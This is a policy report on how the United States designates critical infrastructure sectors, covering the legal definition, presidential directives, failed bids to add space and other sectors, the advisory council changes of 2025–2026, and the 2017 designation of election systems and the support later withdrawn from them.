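# Critical infrastructure designation and AI-enabled cyberattacks

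## What it means to designate critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals, whose loss would gravely damage a country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people. Governments keep official lists of critical infrastructure, and designation means adding a whole sector of the economy, a type of organisation or a single company to such a list. Designation brings mostly help and access to officials in the United States, and legal duties in the European Union. Both arrangements largely predate AI-enabled attacks, meaning cyberattacks in which artificial intelligence (AI) does work that human attackers would otherwise do, such as finding flaws in software or writing malicious programs. These attacks have become cheaper and more frequent, and there are now calls to add data centres, AI companies and space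 systems to the lists. Whether that would help depends on what designation does, which differs a good deal from one list to another.

### The American definition and its test

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001 in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition, now in 42 U.S.C. 5195c, covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on the country's defences, its economy, or its people's health or safety. Harm of any one of these kinds is enough.

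Whether a system counts as critical infrastructure depends only on the consequences of losing it, not on how likely an attack is or how well its owner defends it. The control room of a large regional power grid can qualify even if no one has ever tried to break into it, while an online game that hackers take down every weekend does not, because the country can do without it. An AI tool that makes attacks easier, and so more likely, therefore does not by itself turn anything into critical infrastructure. It could do so indirectly if it let an attacker take down many small systems at once, where the country would barely notice the loss of any one of them.

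Congress set no numerical threshold for "debilitating". The statute covers systems and assets rather than industries. The sectors come from presidential directives, and a sector includes many organisations that would fail the statutory test. A village waterworks, for example, belongs to the water sector, though few people outside the village would be affected if it stopped. Auburn University (2025) complained in an issue brief that there is no consistent understanding of which businesses and systems the term covers, and that thirty years of ever broader use have made it less useful for setting priorities. That is a fair criticism of the sector list but less so of the statute, whose wording is narrow enough if officials apply it one system at a time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), later laws borrow the statute's wording so often that companies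 and agencies have had a stable point of reference for more than two decades.

The Congressional Research Service traces the idea of critical infrastructure to theorists of strategic bombing between the world wars, and to the Allied planners who later looked for the few factories and junctions whose destruction would cripple the Axis economy. The planners had persistent trouble identifying these targets, and the Axis economy often kept functioning after successful strikes. American policy after 2001 began with a similar search for vital assets. It has since shifted partly towards resilience, which means building spare capacity and rehearsing recovery so that the loss of any one asset does less harm and fewer assets are critical.

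### Four presidential directives

Presidents have built the rest of the system by directive, starting before the statute was passed. In Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) of 1998, Bill Clinton described critical infrastructure as the systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government", and told agencies to work with companies to swiftly eliminate any significant vulnerability. The systems were too large for that, so agencies settled for managing the risk. In December 2003, George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 7 (HSPD-7), ordering agencies to identify and prioritise critical infrastructure and protect it against deliberate attack. The directive governed policy for the next decade.

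Barack Obama set the current list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors in Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) in February 2013. The sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport and water. Some contain subsectors, such as elections.

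In April 2024, Joe Biden replaced PPD-21 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept the 16 sectors and made the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the national coordinator for all of them. Congress had created CISA in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). CISA's summary, *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, gives two reasons for the change: the main worry had shifted from terrorism to rivalry between states, and technologies such as AI had advanced. NSM-22 also put more weight on minimum security requirements because a voluntary approach has limits.

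Because presidents created the list of critical infrastructure sectors, a president can change it without Congress. Donald Trump has so far kept the 16 sectors, but in a March 2025 executive order he called on state and local governments to take over more of the work of preparedness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy papers meant to carry out the order were still not available a year later.

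### Three acts that share a name

People use "designation" for three different acts, and arguments about adding a sector often go wrong because each side means a different one.

The American list of critical infrastructure sectors is a way to organise voluntary cooperation. When a president names a sector, the government and the companies in that industry gain standing channels for communicating with each other. Officials do not inspect companies before counting them as part of the sector, and cannot remove a company for poor security.

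The European Union's NIS2 directive of 2022 lists 18 sectors and requires organisations in them to take security measures, enforced through supervision and fines. The American list is similar, but under it a hospital in Ohio is offered help rather than given the obligations that a large hospital in Belgium has under NIS2.

Governments also rank particular assets or companies for their own use, often in secret. The United States has a poor record of doing this, according to the Congressional Research Service. DHS's National Asset Database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had listed each subway station separately. In 2007 Congress required a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic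 for the nation or a region. DHS came to judge nominations by four kinds of harm: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. By May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that CISA and others it interviewed thought the results of the nomination process were still of little use. Some states had declined to send nominations, and several explained that they lacked the expertise to model the effects of a complex system failing. Applying the consequence test to a particular substation or pumping station takes engineering knowledge that many of the people filling in the forms did not have.

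Officials have since turned from assets to companies. In NSM-22, Biden ordered a list of systemically important entities, organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm across the country. In a smaller and more recent effort, CISA picked about 100 companies for talks on hardening their systems, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). A government working group first identified companies with functions vital to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defence. CISA then compared that list with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, including the networks where they had gained a foothold in advance and the targets they spent their research budgets on. It first called the companies that appeared in both. CISA therefore considered the likelihood of an attack, which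 the statute leaves out, when deciding whom to speak to first.

The number could grow. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told Starks that if a port mattered enough, the agency would also need to talk to its power and telecommunications suppliers. Some of the companies have gone through assessments of how they would isolate and recover their systems.

### What an American sector receives

Each sector on the American list has a responsible federal agency, called its sector risk management agency. The Environmental Protection Agency fills this role for water and the Department of Energy for energy. CISA is responsible for eight sectors, including chemicals, dams, communications and information technology, and for the elections subsector. The responsible agency assesses the risks its sector faces, writes a plan for managing them and passes on information about threats. For a company with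 no other regulator in Washington, this may be the first office there whose job includes responding to its questions.

Each designated sector then gets two coordinating councils. The government council brings together the federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies with responsibilities in the sector. The sector council represents the owners and operators, and CISA's *Charters and Membership* page describes such councils as self-organised and self-governed. The councils give each side a standing body to negotiate with, which an industry of several thousand firms would otherwise lack.

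A designated sector usually also has an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body through which organisations in one field exchange warnings about threats. Hospitals and water utilities each have one. An industry can found an ISAC without being designated, as space companies have done. Organisations in the designated sectors can also use CISA's free cybersecurity and physical security services, and the councils give companies a place to talk to the government in confidence.

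Being on the American list imposes no security duty by itself. A company in a listed sector may ignore its council, decline the free services and leave its systems unpatched without breaking any rule that comes from the list. Many such companies do have security duties under other laws, some of which use the 2001 definition to determine whom they cover. NSM-22 did not change this. According to the law firm Freshfields, Biden told agencies to review by January 2025 what powers they had to require minimum measures, and to draft requests to Congress where those powers fell short. He would hardly have needed to do so if the list already bound the companies on it.

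### The legal shelter for confidential talks

The confidential talks need a legal exemption, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires advisory groups to give public notice of their meetings, hold them in the open, keep public records and have a balanced membership. Few companies will describe their weak points under those conditions. The Homeland Security Act lets the secretary of homeland security exempt committees from these rules, and in 2006 DHS used that power to set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Councils from every sector met with the government under this exemption for nearly twenty years.

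CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official, explains that the exemption let councils meet privately at short notice, choose members for their expertise, and operate without public record-keeping. The exemption did not shield documents from the Freedom of Information Act, although many participants believed it did. The former official also concedes that some councils had stagnant memberships, raised barriers to newcomers, and gave advice of uneven quality.

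Congress had authorised committees of this kind but had never written CIPAC into law, so Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem was able to abolish it with a notice in March 2025. Other channels stayed open, including CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and a threat analysis centre at the Department of Energy, but the sector councils could no longer advise the government as a group without triggering the open-meeting rules. The oil and natural gas sector then stopped sharing the findings of its cyber working group until DHS restored legal protection, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

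A Federal Register notice on 1 July 2026 announced the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience, Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It runs for two years at a time, and the secretary can renew it without limit. The notice exempts ANCHOR-CI, like its predecessor, from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. In addition to the sector councils, the notice provides for cross-sector councils, regional councils, and industry councils for businesses that span several sectors.

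Observers disagree about how much of the old protection has returned. FDD holds that the new body preserves CIPAC's legal protections. The news site Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators, and quoted security officials from the health and water ISACs who were uneasy about the omission. Both accounts can be right, because the exemption from open meetings, which has returned, is separate from what a company risks when it admits a breach in front of government officials. The ISACs are the better guide to whether that risk will keep companies from talking, because their members would be the ones admitting breaches.

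Industries used to choose their own representatives on the councils. Now the sector risk management agencies can recommend members, but the director of CISA approves or removes them and can appoint more. A company that the director appoints gets a seat on a council, but the appointment does not designate it as critical infrastructure or give it any security duty. HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, an article by Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official who now runs a non-profit for cross-sector coordination, points out that the notice leaves out much of what the old charter spelled out, such as ethics requirements and membership lists, presumably for later bylaws.

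Murray names cloud providers, data centre operators and space companies among the businesses that serve many sectors but don't clearly belong to any one of them. An industry council could bring them into the talks without the need for a seventeenth sector.

AI has made that choice more pressing. It reduces the effort an attack takes, so attackers can now target organisations that were once too small to be worth their time. These organisations have the most use for the free help that comes with designation. Hospitals, banks and government offices also now rely on data centres and on the companies that supply AI models, so the loss of one of these suppliers might itself meet the 2001 statutory test. Under the statute, this growing dependence affects who belongs in the category, while the rise in attacks affects only what the government should do for those already in it.

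## How sectors won or were refused a place on the US list

The list of 16 sectors is less settled than it looks, though it has barely changed since 2013. In a report required by section 9002(b) of the 2021 defence authorisation act, DHS (2021) counted at least 12 changes between 1996 and 2017. At least six of them also changed which agencies led particular sectors. Since 2017 officials have considered several additions, chiefly space systems, but have made none. Importance alone does not explain which candidates were added. The last two additions each needed only the approval of the secretary of homeland security, while later candidates needed several departments to agree on who would be in charge.

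### From eight systems to sixteen sectors

Clinton's first list, in a 1996 executive order, had eight entries: telecommunications, electric power, oil and gas, banking and finance, transport, water supply, emergency services and the continuity of government. Two years later, he assigned lead agencies in PDD-63. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration enlarged the list to 14 sectors in its 2002 homeland security strategy, including food, agriculture, the chemical industry, defence manufacturers, and postal and shipping services.

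In 2003 the administration created a second category, called key assets and later key resources, for nuclear power plants, dams, government buildings, large commercial sites and national monuments. An asset could qualify if its destruction would "profoundly damage our national prestige, and confidence", which brought places like the Statue of Liberty into a policy otherwise concerned with power and water. The 2001 statute has no such test, and the loss of a monument may cause little of the harm the statute covers.

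Bush's HSPD-7, issued at the end of 2003, covered both categories. It included all of today's sectors except critical manufacturing, plus two that are no longer separate sectors: national monuments and icons, and postal and shipping.

HSPD-7 also let the secretary of homeland security create sectors. The secretary first used that power in 2008 to add critical manufacturing, which brought the total to 18. Bush had already mentioned manufacturing in a 2001 executive order. The Congressional Research Service describes the sector as companies that process raw materials and make specialised parts essential to other industries, particularly transport, defence, electricity and construction. The case for including it therefore rests on what it supplies to other industries, and space advocates now make the same argument.

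Obama cut the list to 16 sectors in PPD-21. He dropped the distinction between sectors and key resources. Monuments and icons became a subsector of government facilities, and postal and shipping became a subsector of transport. DHS's history of the list gives no reason for the mergers, but they look administrative. Governments own many of the monuments, mail travels by road and air, and neither field obviously needed its own lead agency and two councils. The Interior Department, which had led on monuments, no longer led a whole sector.

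DHS gained the most from these changes. It led 5 of the 14 sectors in the 2002 strategy and led or jointly led 10 of the 16 by 2013.

### Who decides

Presidents have rewritten the list by directive about once a decade, and between rewrites the secretary of homeland security could add to it. Obama kept that arrangement in PPD-21, which directed the secretary to evaluate the need for changes periodically and to approve them after consulting the president's homeland security adviser. Secretary Jeh Johnson used this power in January 2017 to make election systems a subsector. Congress could also add a sector by statute, though none of the current 16 was added that way.

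In 2021 Congress set a procedure for changing the list (*Sector Risk Management Agencies*, 6 U.S.C. 652a). At least once every five years, the secretary of homeland security must evaluate the list, in consultation with the director of CISA and the heads of the sector risk management agencies, and recommend changes to the president "as appropriate". The president then has 180 days to review them, revise the list if he sees fit, and send Congress his reasons for accepting or rejecting the recommendations. The government must publish any designation of a sector in the Federal Register.

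In its 2021 report, DHS proposed that the Federal Senior Leadership Council, a committee of senior officials from the departments with infrastructure duties, develop the process for changing the list and make decisions by consensus. This makes sense because a new sector needs help from departments that may already deal with the industry, but it also gives each department a chance to hold a candidate back.

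### The four tests

The report also proposed criteria, because officials had been changing the list without consistent ones. DHS admitted that no law defined a sector and that agencies had no agreed definition of a subsector. Its appendix puts five questions to a candidate. The first two both concern whether the candidate forms a coherent whole, so the questions come down to four tests:

1. The candidate is a logical collection of assets, systems or networks, and it provides a common function to the economy, government or society.
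2. Its disruption could have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or public health or safety.
3. It faces risks that existing mechanisms, policies and governance structures do not fully address.
4. Its main organisations need to maintain a partnership beyond whatever collaboration they already have.

A candidate that passes all four tests should be recommended for designation. But DHS described the exercise as a deliberation that might produce several alternatives, so a pass is not binding.

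Only the test of debilitating impact comes from the 2001 statute. The others concern whether a new sector would be administratively useful, so officials could find an industry vital and still leave it off the list because someone else already looks after it. The governance-gap test is also loose. Hardly any industry has all of its risks "fully" addressed, so supporters can almost always find a gap, and opponents can point to an agency that is working on it.

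The existing sectors never had to pass these tests. It would be hard to show that commercial facilities, a sector of shops, hotels, offices and places of recreation, share a common function or that disrupting them would cripple the country. DHS recommended that CISA apply the tests to the current sectors in phases. It suggested that merging some sectors might make sense and gave emergency services as an example, since governments provide or oversee most emergency services. It also noted that the framework did not include construction.

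DHS warned that too many sectors could fragment the work, which was a reason to add new ones sparingly. It cited a 2018 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, in which the United States had well above the average number of sectors.

### Space systems against the tests

Space systems consist of satellites, the sites that launch them, and the ground stations and radio links that control them. Companies and agencies in the field share equipment, suppliers and many threats, but their services differ a good deal. GPS satellites provide position and time, while others carry telephone and internet traffic, monitor the weather or photograph the ground.

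The Biden administration thought this variety counted against making space a separate sector. A senior official told reporters that space was "really a part of so many different sectors", according to Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update but maintains status quo* (2024). But every other sector also uses electricity and information technology, and serving many industries is close to the definition of critical manufacturing. The same objection would disqualify several existing sectors, and space is at least as coherent as they are.

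The potential consequences of failure make a strong case for including some space systems and a weak case for others. Power grids, phone networks and banks use the time signal from GPS satellites to keep their equipment and records synchronised, so a long outage would affect several sectors at once. Losing a space tourism company would have no such effect. This need not rule out a space sector, because every existing sector also contains organisations the country could do without.

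The two sides disagree about the gap in governance. Opponents can point out that existing sectors already cover some satellites. When Congress created DHS in 2002, it required a national plan covering telecommunications systems "including satellites", and the communications sector today includes satellite communications. Makers of military satellites fit within the defence industry. Navigation, weather and imaging satellites fit less neatly, and a company that launches all these kinds of satellite has no obvious sector.

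In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 national critical functions, services such as supplying electricity that depend on several industries at once, so that officials could study a service without first deciding which sector owned it. If agencies used this framework seriously, space would have less need for its own sector. But DHS conceded in 2021 that the lead agencies had not yet adopted it as a shared model, and Biden did not mention it in NSM-22, as the Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) points out. The administration was therefore relying on existing sectors to cover space while leaving out the main tool for studying risks that fall between them. This seems to leave a real gap in how space is covered, though a better-run framework could narrow it without any change to the list of sectors.

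Space companies founded their own ISAC in 2019, and in May 2021 CISA set up a working group of officials and industry representatives to advise on good security practice for space infrastructure. Supporters of designation can fairly say that these efforts show an industry willing to do the work, while opponents can reply that the industry organised itself without being on the list. The working group appears to have lapsed, since a former CISA official wrote in CyberScoop in July 2026 that the agency could "revive" it under ANCHOR-CI. Designation would not necessarily have kept it going, because the councils of all 16 designated sectors lost their legal cover when Noem abolished CIPAC in 2025.

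### How space was refused

DHS came close to endorsing a space sector in the section 9002(b) report of 12 November 2021, writing that its findings highlighted "an opportunity to designate a Space Sector and Bioeconomy Sector", depending on a review. But it formally recommended only that officials evaluate each candidate against the tests. Under 6 U.S.C. 652a, the president must explain to Congress why he rejects a recommendation. Because DHS had not recommended a space sector, Biden could leave space out without giving a reason.

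On 7 November 2022, almost a year after the date on the report, Biden wrote to Congress that he intended to carry out its recommendations, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. Members of Congress also tried to create a space sector directly through legislation. They introduced bills in the 2021–2022 Congress and the next one, but none became law.

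Biden did not make space a critical infrastructure sector in NSM-22 in April 2024. The senior official who briefed reporters said that it "did not at this time make sense" to separate space from the existing sectors, and that the Federal Senior Leadership Council had taken part in the decision. Officials would later revisit whether space should become a sector or a subsector. The explanation, as Nextgov reported it, addressed overlap between sectors but not the consequences of satellite failure.

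Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, said in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) that attempts to carve out a space sector were "as complicated as trying to find an owner". Every department had to agree on which agency would lead, which made the documents very hard to finish.

Nobody could settle which agency should lead a space sector because several already have a role in space. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the Federal Communications Commission licenses the radio frequencies that satellites use, and the Commerce Department licenses private satellites that photograph the Earth. The Space Force runs GPS, and NASA has deep technical knowledge but does not regulate the industry. Under the 2021 report's procedure for choosing a lead agency, officials first check whether a department qualifies for a seat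 on the sector's government council, and then whether it can carry out the duties of the role. If several pass, officials should prefer the one with the most expertise, the trust of the industry and the money to do the job. For space, a different agency would rank highest on each of these criteria.

The choice of a lead agency is not among the four tests, and DHS meant officials to consider it only after a candidate had passed them. In practice it seems to have mattered at least as much as the tests. The two most recent additions, critical manufacturing in 2008 and elections in 2017, both went to DHS, so the secretary who approved each one did not have to persuade another department to take on the work or give it up. Two cases are limited evidence, and a schools subsector added in 2006 went to the Department of Education, but the pattern fits DHS's own observation that new sectors had largely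 gone to DHS since its creation.

Advocates have kept pressing for the designation of space systems. CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional commission on cyber strategy, called for it in April 2023. Overell and Fixler (2026) addressed their argument to Congress in *Space Critical Infrastructure*, a November 2026 study for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. According to RNTF's *Make Space a Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a post by a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, the study urges lawmakers to make the designation themselves. A statute would avoid the need for consensus among the departments, but Congress would then have to choose the lead agency.

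### The bioeconomy and cloud computing

The bioeconomy is the part of the economy that relies on biological resources such as plants and microorganisms. The 2021 report included it alongside space, and both were dropped in 2024, though the bioeconomy drew less public argument. The case for treating it as a single sector is weaker than the case for space. A seed company, a vaccine factory and a laboratory that stores genetic data share some science, but they serve different customers and already deal with different departments. The health care sector includes makers of medicines, and the food and agriculture sector includes farms.

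Biotechnology's supporters in Congress have since stopped asking for it to become its own sector. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes two bills that a bipartisan group introduced in September 2026. One would direct DHS to plan how to protect biotechnology and biomanufacturing as critical infrastructure, starting by identifying and contacting the key companies. The other would ensure that critical infrastructure includes systems holding genetic sequences and sensitive biometric data, and would give CISA new staff for this work. The bills followed cyberattacks on two large companies, Boston Scientific and Amgen.

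Senator Todd Young, one of the sponsors, still spoke of "designating biotech as critical infrastructure", although neither bill would add to the 16 sectors. By giving the work to DHS and leaving the list alone, the sponsors avoid the question that stopped space, which was which agency should lead a new sector. Biotech companies would get attention from CISA without a lead agency or councils of their own, which may suit an industry that already deals with the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture.

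Cloud computing companies, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet, have received less consideration. Hayden named them in 2026, along with space, among the industries that had argued for designation. DHS did not put them up for evaluation in 2021. They would easily pass the test of consequences, because a flaw at one large provider can harm hospitals, pipelines, water utilities and banks at the same time, as the former CISA official wrote in CyberScoop.

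A separate sector for cloud companies is harder to justify because they already belong to one. Information technology covers hardware makers, software developers, service providers and the internet itself. CISA leads that sector but has no power to regulate it, as Nextgov noted in 2022. A seventeenth sector would not make cloud providers meet security standards, because the US list imposes no standards on anyone. They also do not need a new sector to gain a formal role, since the director of CISA can now appoint them to a council.

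### Schools, on the list since 2006

A place on the list can mean little, as the case of schools shows. The first National Infrastructure Protection Plan, in 2006, created an education facilities subsector within the government facilities sector and made the Department of Education responsible for it. Schools have counted as part of a critical infrastructure sector for twenty years, longer than steelworks or voting machines.

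The education facilities subsector belongs to the government facilities sector, which the Congressional Research Service puts at nearly 900,000 structures owned or leased by all levels of government. DHS and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, lead the sector jointly. In its 2021 report, DHS mentioned education facilities only to record the founding of the subsector. Subsectors are not guaranteed a council, budget or staff. DHS wrote in the same report that some sectors set up coordinating bodies for their subsectors, while others set up only working groups.

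A school district can ask for CISA's free services. For further help, it depends on a lead agency with other priorities. Officials at several lead agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2023 that they had limited or no dedicated money for the role. Local governments, which include most school districts, receive warnings about cyberattacks through the Multi-State ISAC. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled funding that made up half of the ISAC's operating budget for the rest of the fiscal year. Later that year, state officials reported that support from CISA's regional offices had also diminished.

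This evidence doesn't measure what a typical school receives, and some districts may benefit from the free services. But it shows that the help depends on appropriations and staff, which Congress and the administration can cut without changing the list. An industry that gains only designation should expect to be treated more like schools than banks.

Industries also differ in how well they have organized themselves. Food companies founded an ISAC in 2002, the year food and agriculture joined the list, and closed it in 2008 because too few companies used it. Food companies later worked through a special interest group inside the information technology ISAC until 2023, when they relaunched the group as the food and agriculture ISAC. The space industry built its ISAC without having any official status. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that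 the 16 sectors were "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". That is an argument for fixing the weak sectors before adding new ones, though an industry that already runs its own ISAC would start in a better position than some that joined the list years ago.

### The review due in 2026

Under 6 U.S.C. 652a, DHS must evaluate the list of sectors every five years, which should have reopened all of these cases. Congress gave DHS until the end of June 2021 for the initial review, and DHS finished its report that November. Even if the five years run from the date of the report, the next evaluation was due in November 2026. By early December, there was no public sign that DHS had completed it, and the list still had 16 sectors.

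The most likely explanation is that DHS is waiting for the White House. Trump's March 2025 order gave the national security adviser 180 days to review NSM-22, which contains the current list. In April 2025 CISA told auditors that it had paused work on NSM-22 during the review and did not expect final guidance until June 2026, according to a status note on GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). GAO recorded in a separate note that, as of July 2026, CISA could not begin new risk assessments for individual sectors until the review ended.

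The pause may be a practical reason for delay, but it does not change the duty. Congress made no exception in section 652a for a president who is rewriting the underlying directive. It also set no penalty for missing the date, and DHS could satisfy the law by evaluating the list and recommending nothing. CISA aims to finish the related work on guidance to the lead agencies by 31 March 2027.

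## The 2017 designation of election systems

Election systems were designated critical infrastructure in January 2017, a status that space companies have sought without success. Many state election officials had opposed the designation, but state officials came to value the federal help that followed. Although the designation remained in place, most of that help stopped in 2025.

### Russian probing and Johnson's proposal

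Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Its hackers obtained and released campaign emails and scanned state voter registration systems for weaknesses, according to The Hill's *Multiple threats to election systems prompt US cybersecurity agency to boost cooperation*. Poll workers use registration records to decide who may vote, so an attacker who altered the records could cause long queues and disputes on election day without access to a voting machine.

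DHS could warn the states about this but could not tell them what to do. The Constitution leaves the running of federal elections mainly to the states, and thousands of county and town offices do the work. In August 2016 Jeh Johnson, then secretary of homeland security, suggested that DHS consider designating election systems as critical infrastructure. The reaction was hostile in both parties. On 28 September the four leaders of Congress, two Republicans and two Democrats, wrote that they would oppose any use of designation to exercise "any degree of control over the states' administration of elections".

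Johnson waited until after the election to make the designation. On 6 January 2017, two weeks before he left office, he made election systems a subsector of the government facilities sector, which already included schools. The intelligence agencies published a declassified report on Russian interference the same day, according to SC Magazine's *DHS designates election systems as critical infrastructure under government facilities category*.

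*Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure* (2017) defines the subsector to include polling places, storage sites, vote-counting centres, registration databases, voting machines, and the systems that manage elections and report results. Johnson acknowledged that many state and local officials opposed the designation. He wrote that it "does not mean a federal takeover, regulation, oversight or intrusion concerning elections". It let DHS give election officials priority for cybersecurity help, "but only for those who request it". He also expected it to make confidential talks about weaknesses easier, and to signal to other countries that the United States would protect its election systems as it did its other critical infrastructure.

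### The states' case against it

The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) represents the officials who oversee elections in most states. In a statement on 9 January, NASS (2017) called the designation "legally and historically unprecedented". Its members adopted a bipartisan resolution opposing the designation by voice vote on 18 February. In *States Form Election Cybersecurity Task Force* (2017), NASS asked the new Trump administration to rescind the designation.

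The secretaries' main concern was state control. Johnson had promised in a press release that help would be voluntary, but he was about to leave office and the promise did not bind his successors. Officials worried that DHS would later add security mandates or reporting requirements, or take a role in guarding polling places. The Election Assistance Commission, a small bipartisan federal agency that supports the states, collected dozens of unanswered questions from election administrators about what the department might do. A NASS spokeswoman told eWEEK that some members were deeply troubled that DHS had put no limits in writing.

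The secretaries also disputed that everything on Johnson's list was critical. In NASS's resolution, they pointed out that states keep backup copies of registration databases and that election-night reporting systems do not determine the certified count. This is a good argument under the 2001 statute's test of consequences, since a crashed results website would embarrass a state without changing who won. The argument is weaker for registration databases, because a backup helps only if officials notice the tampering before people try to vote.

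NASS saw the decentralised structure of American elections as a defence. An attacker would have to break into many separate offices, and most of their equipment has little connection to the internet. The association said there was no credible evidence that anyone had hacked voting machines or the vote count in any state in 2016. But hackers had probed registration systems, many of which states run centrally. Decentralisation also leaves a county office with a handful of staff to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

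The last complaint was about consultation. Johnson had said that he would not designate elections without a thorough discussion with the secretaries. On Thursday 5 January he held a call, which DHS had billed as a chance to hear his current thinking, and described designation as "simply the right and obvious thing to do". The same sentence appeared in his press release the next evening. McCormick (2017), a member of the Election Assistance Commission, concluded that he had been reading from a draft and had already decided. But Johnson's department had been reviewing the question for months, and he wrote that he and his staff had consulted many state and local officials. He seems to have heard their objections and overruled them.

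Relations were bad enough that the secretaries also alleged in the resolution that DHS had tried to break into several states' systems. The department's inspector general investigated Georgia's complaint that year and attributed the activity to routine network traffic.

John Kelly, Trump's first secretary of homeland security, told a House committee on 7 February 2017 that he intended to keep the designation, and he did.

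### What the subsector received

Over the next two years most states came to accept the designation. Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) credits much of the change to Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, and Matt Masterson, who led its election work. They repeated at conference after conference that the states were in charge. Matt Crane, then the clerk of Arapahoe County in Colorado, had feared the agency would go too far. He later worked for CISA as a contractor, helping other counties use its services.

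The subsector got the usual two councils, one for government and one for industry, and the industry council included makers of voting machines. In CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan 2024 Status Update* (2024), council members said their job was to identify what election offices needed and to maintain a proper division of labour, with states and localities responsible for elections.

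The Elections Infrastructure ISAC followed in February 2018. The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that already ran the Multi-State ISAC, operated it with federal money, so election offices could join free. All 50 states had joined by late 2018. Members could communicate through an online portal. According to StateScoop, the center also distributed more than 1,000 "Albert" sensors, which watch an office's network for unusual activity.

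CISA scanned election offices' systems for known flaws and sent staff to assess their cyber defences and the physical security of polling places. It also ran tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined emergency. It eventually placed election advisers in its ten regional offices, and in 2024 it hired ten more people with long experience of running elections.

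Secret intelligence was harder for the states to get by themselves. According to NASS (2026), most chief state election officials hold secret clearances, and many hold top secret clearances, through a programme that CISA runs for the subsector. In 2020 CISA and the FBI used these channels to warn the states that Iranian hackers were targeting election systems, officials and voters. Information that local officials sent back helped the agencies work out what the Iranians were doing.

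### What came from Congress

Johnson's designation directly produced the councils, legal protection for their private talks, and higher priority for DHS's help. These cost little. Many of DHS's services didn't depend on the designation. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Impact of cuts to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2025) lists the scans, assessments and training as services for state and local governments in general. States and DHS had also exchanged information about threats during the 2016 campaign, before the designation.

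The Center for Internet Security founded the elections ISAC because of the designation, but the ISAC was free only because CISA spent appropriated money on it. That money came out of roughly $10 million a year that went to the center's two ISACs.

Congress supplied most of the money. It voted $380 million for election security grants to the states in March 2018 and another $425 million in December 2019, in time for the 2020 election. The Election Assistance Commission distributed both sums under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, and the states could have received them even if Johnson had not made the designation. In March 2020 Congress provided a further $400 million for running elections during the pandemic. Congress also created CISA, which did not depend on the designation for its existence.

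The designation may have helped persuade Congress to fund election security. Russian interference gave lawmakers a reason to act anyway, and there is no way to tell how much they would have spent without the designation. But the two security grants totaled $805 million, many times what the ISACs received, and nothing in the law governing the grants depended on whether elections were critical infrastructure.

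### The withdrawal of 2025

In February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, CISA's executive director, Bridget Bean, ordered a review of the agency's election work, Livesay (2025) reported in *CISA provides update on elimination of election info-sharing group*. DHS suspended the work during the review.

The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) asked in 2017 for the designation of election systems to be withdrawn. On 21 February 2025, its president, a Democrat from Minnesota, and its president-elect, a Republican from Mississippi, wrote to Kristi Noem, the new secretary of homeland security (NASS, 2025). They mentioned the 2017 designation and said that the department's services had helped election offices defend themselves against foreign governments and criminals. Padilla and Morelle (2025), two Democrats on the congressional committees that oversee elections, noted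 that the secretaries of state had also praised the physical security assessments and the briefings on foreign threats.

In her reply of 7 March, Noem (2025) wrote that CISA was reviewing all its election security funding, products, services and positions. She assured the secretaries that they could still get assessments and tabletop exercises from CISA's advisers and the Multi-State ISAC, but did not mention the elections ISAC. Within two weeks CISA had ended its support for that group, and the Center for Internet Security's *EI-ISAC* page carried a notice that the center no longer supported it because DHS had terminated the funding. CISA also forced out its regional election advisers, who were among the roughly 1,000 staff it lost.

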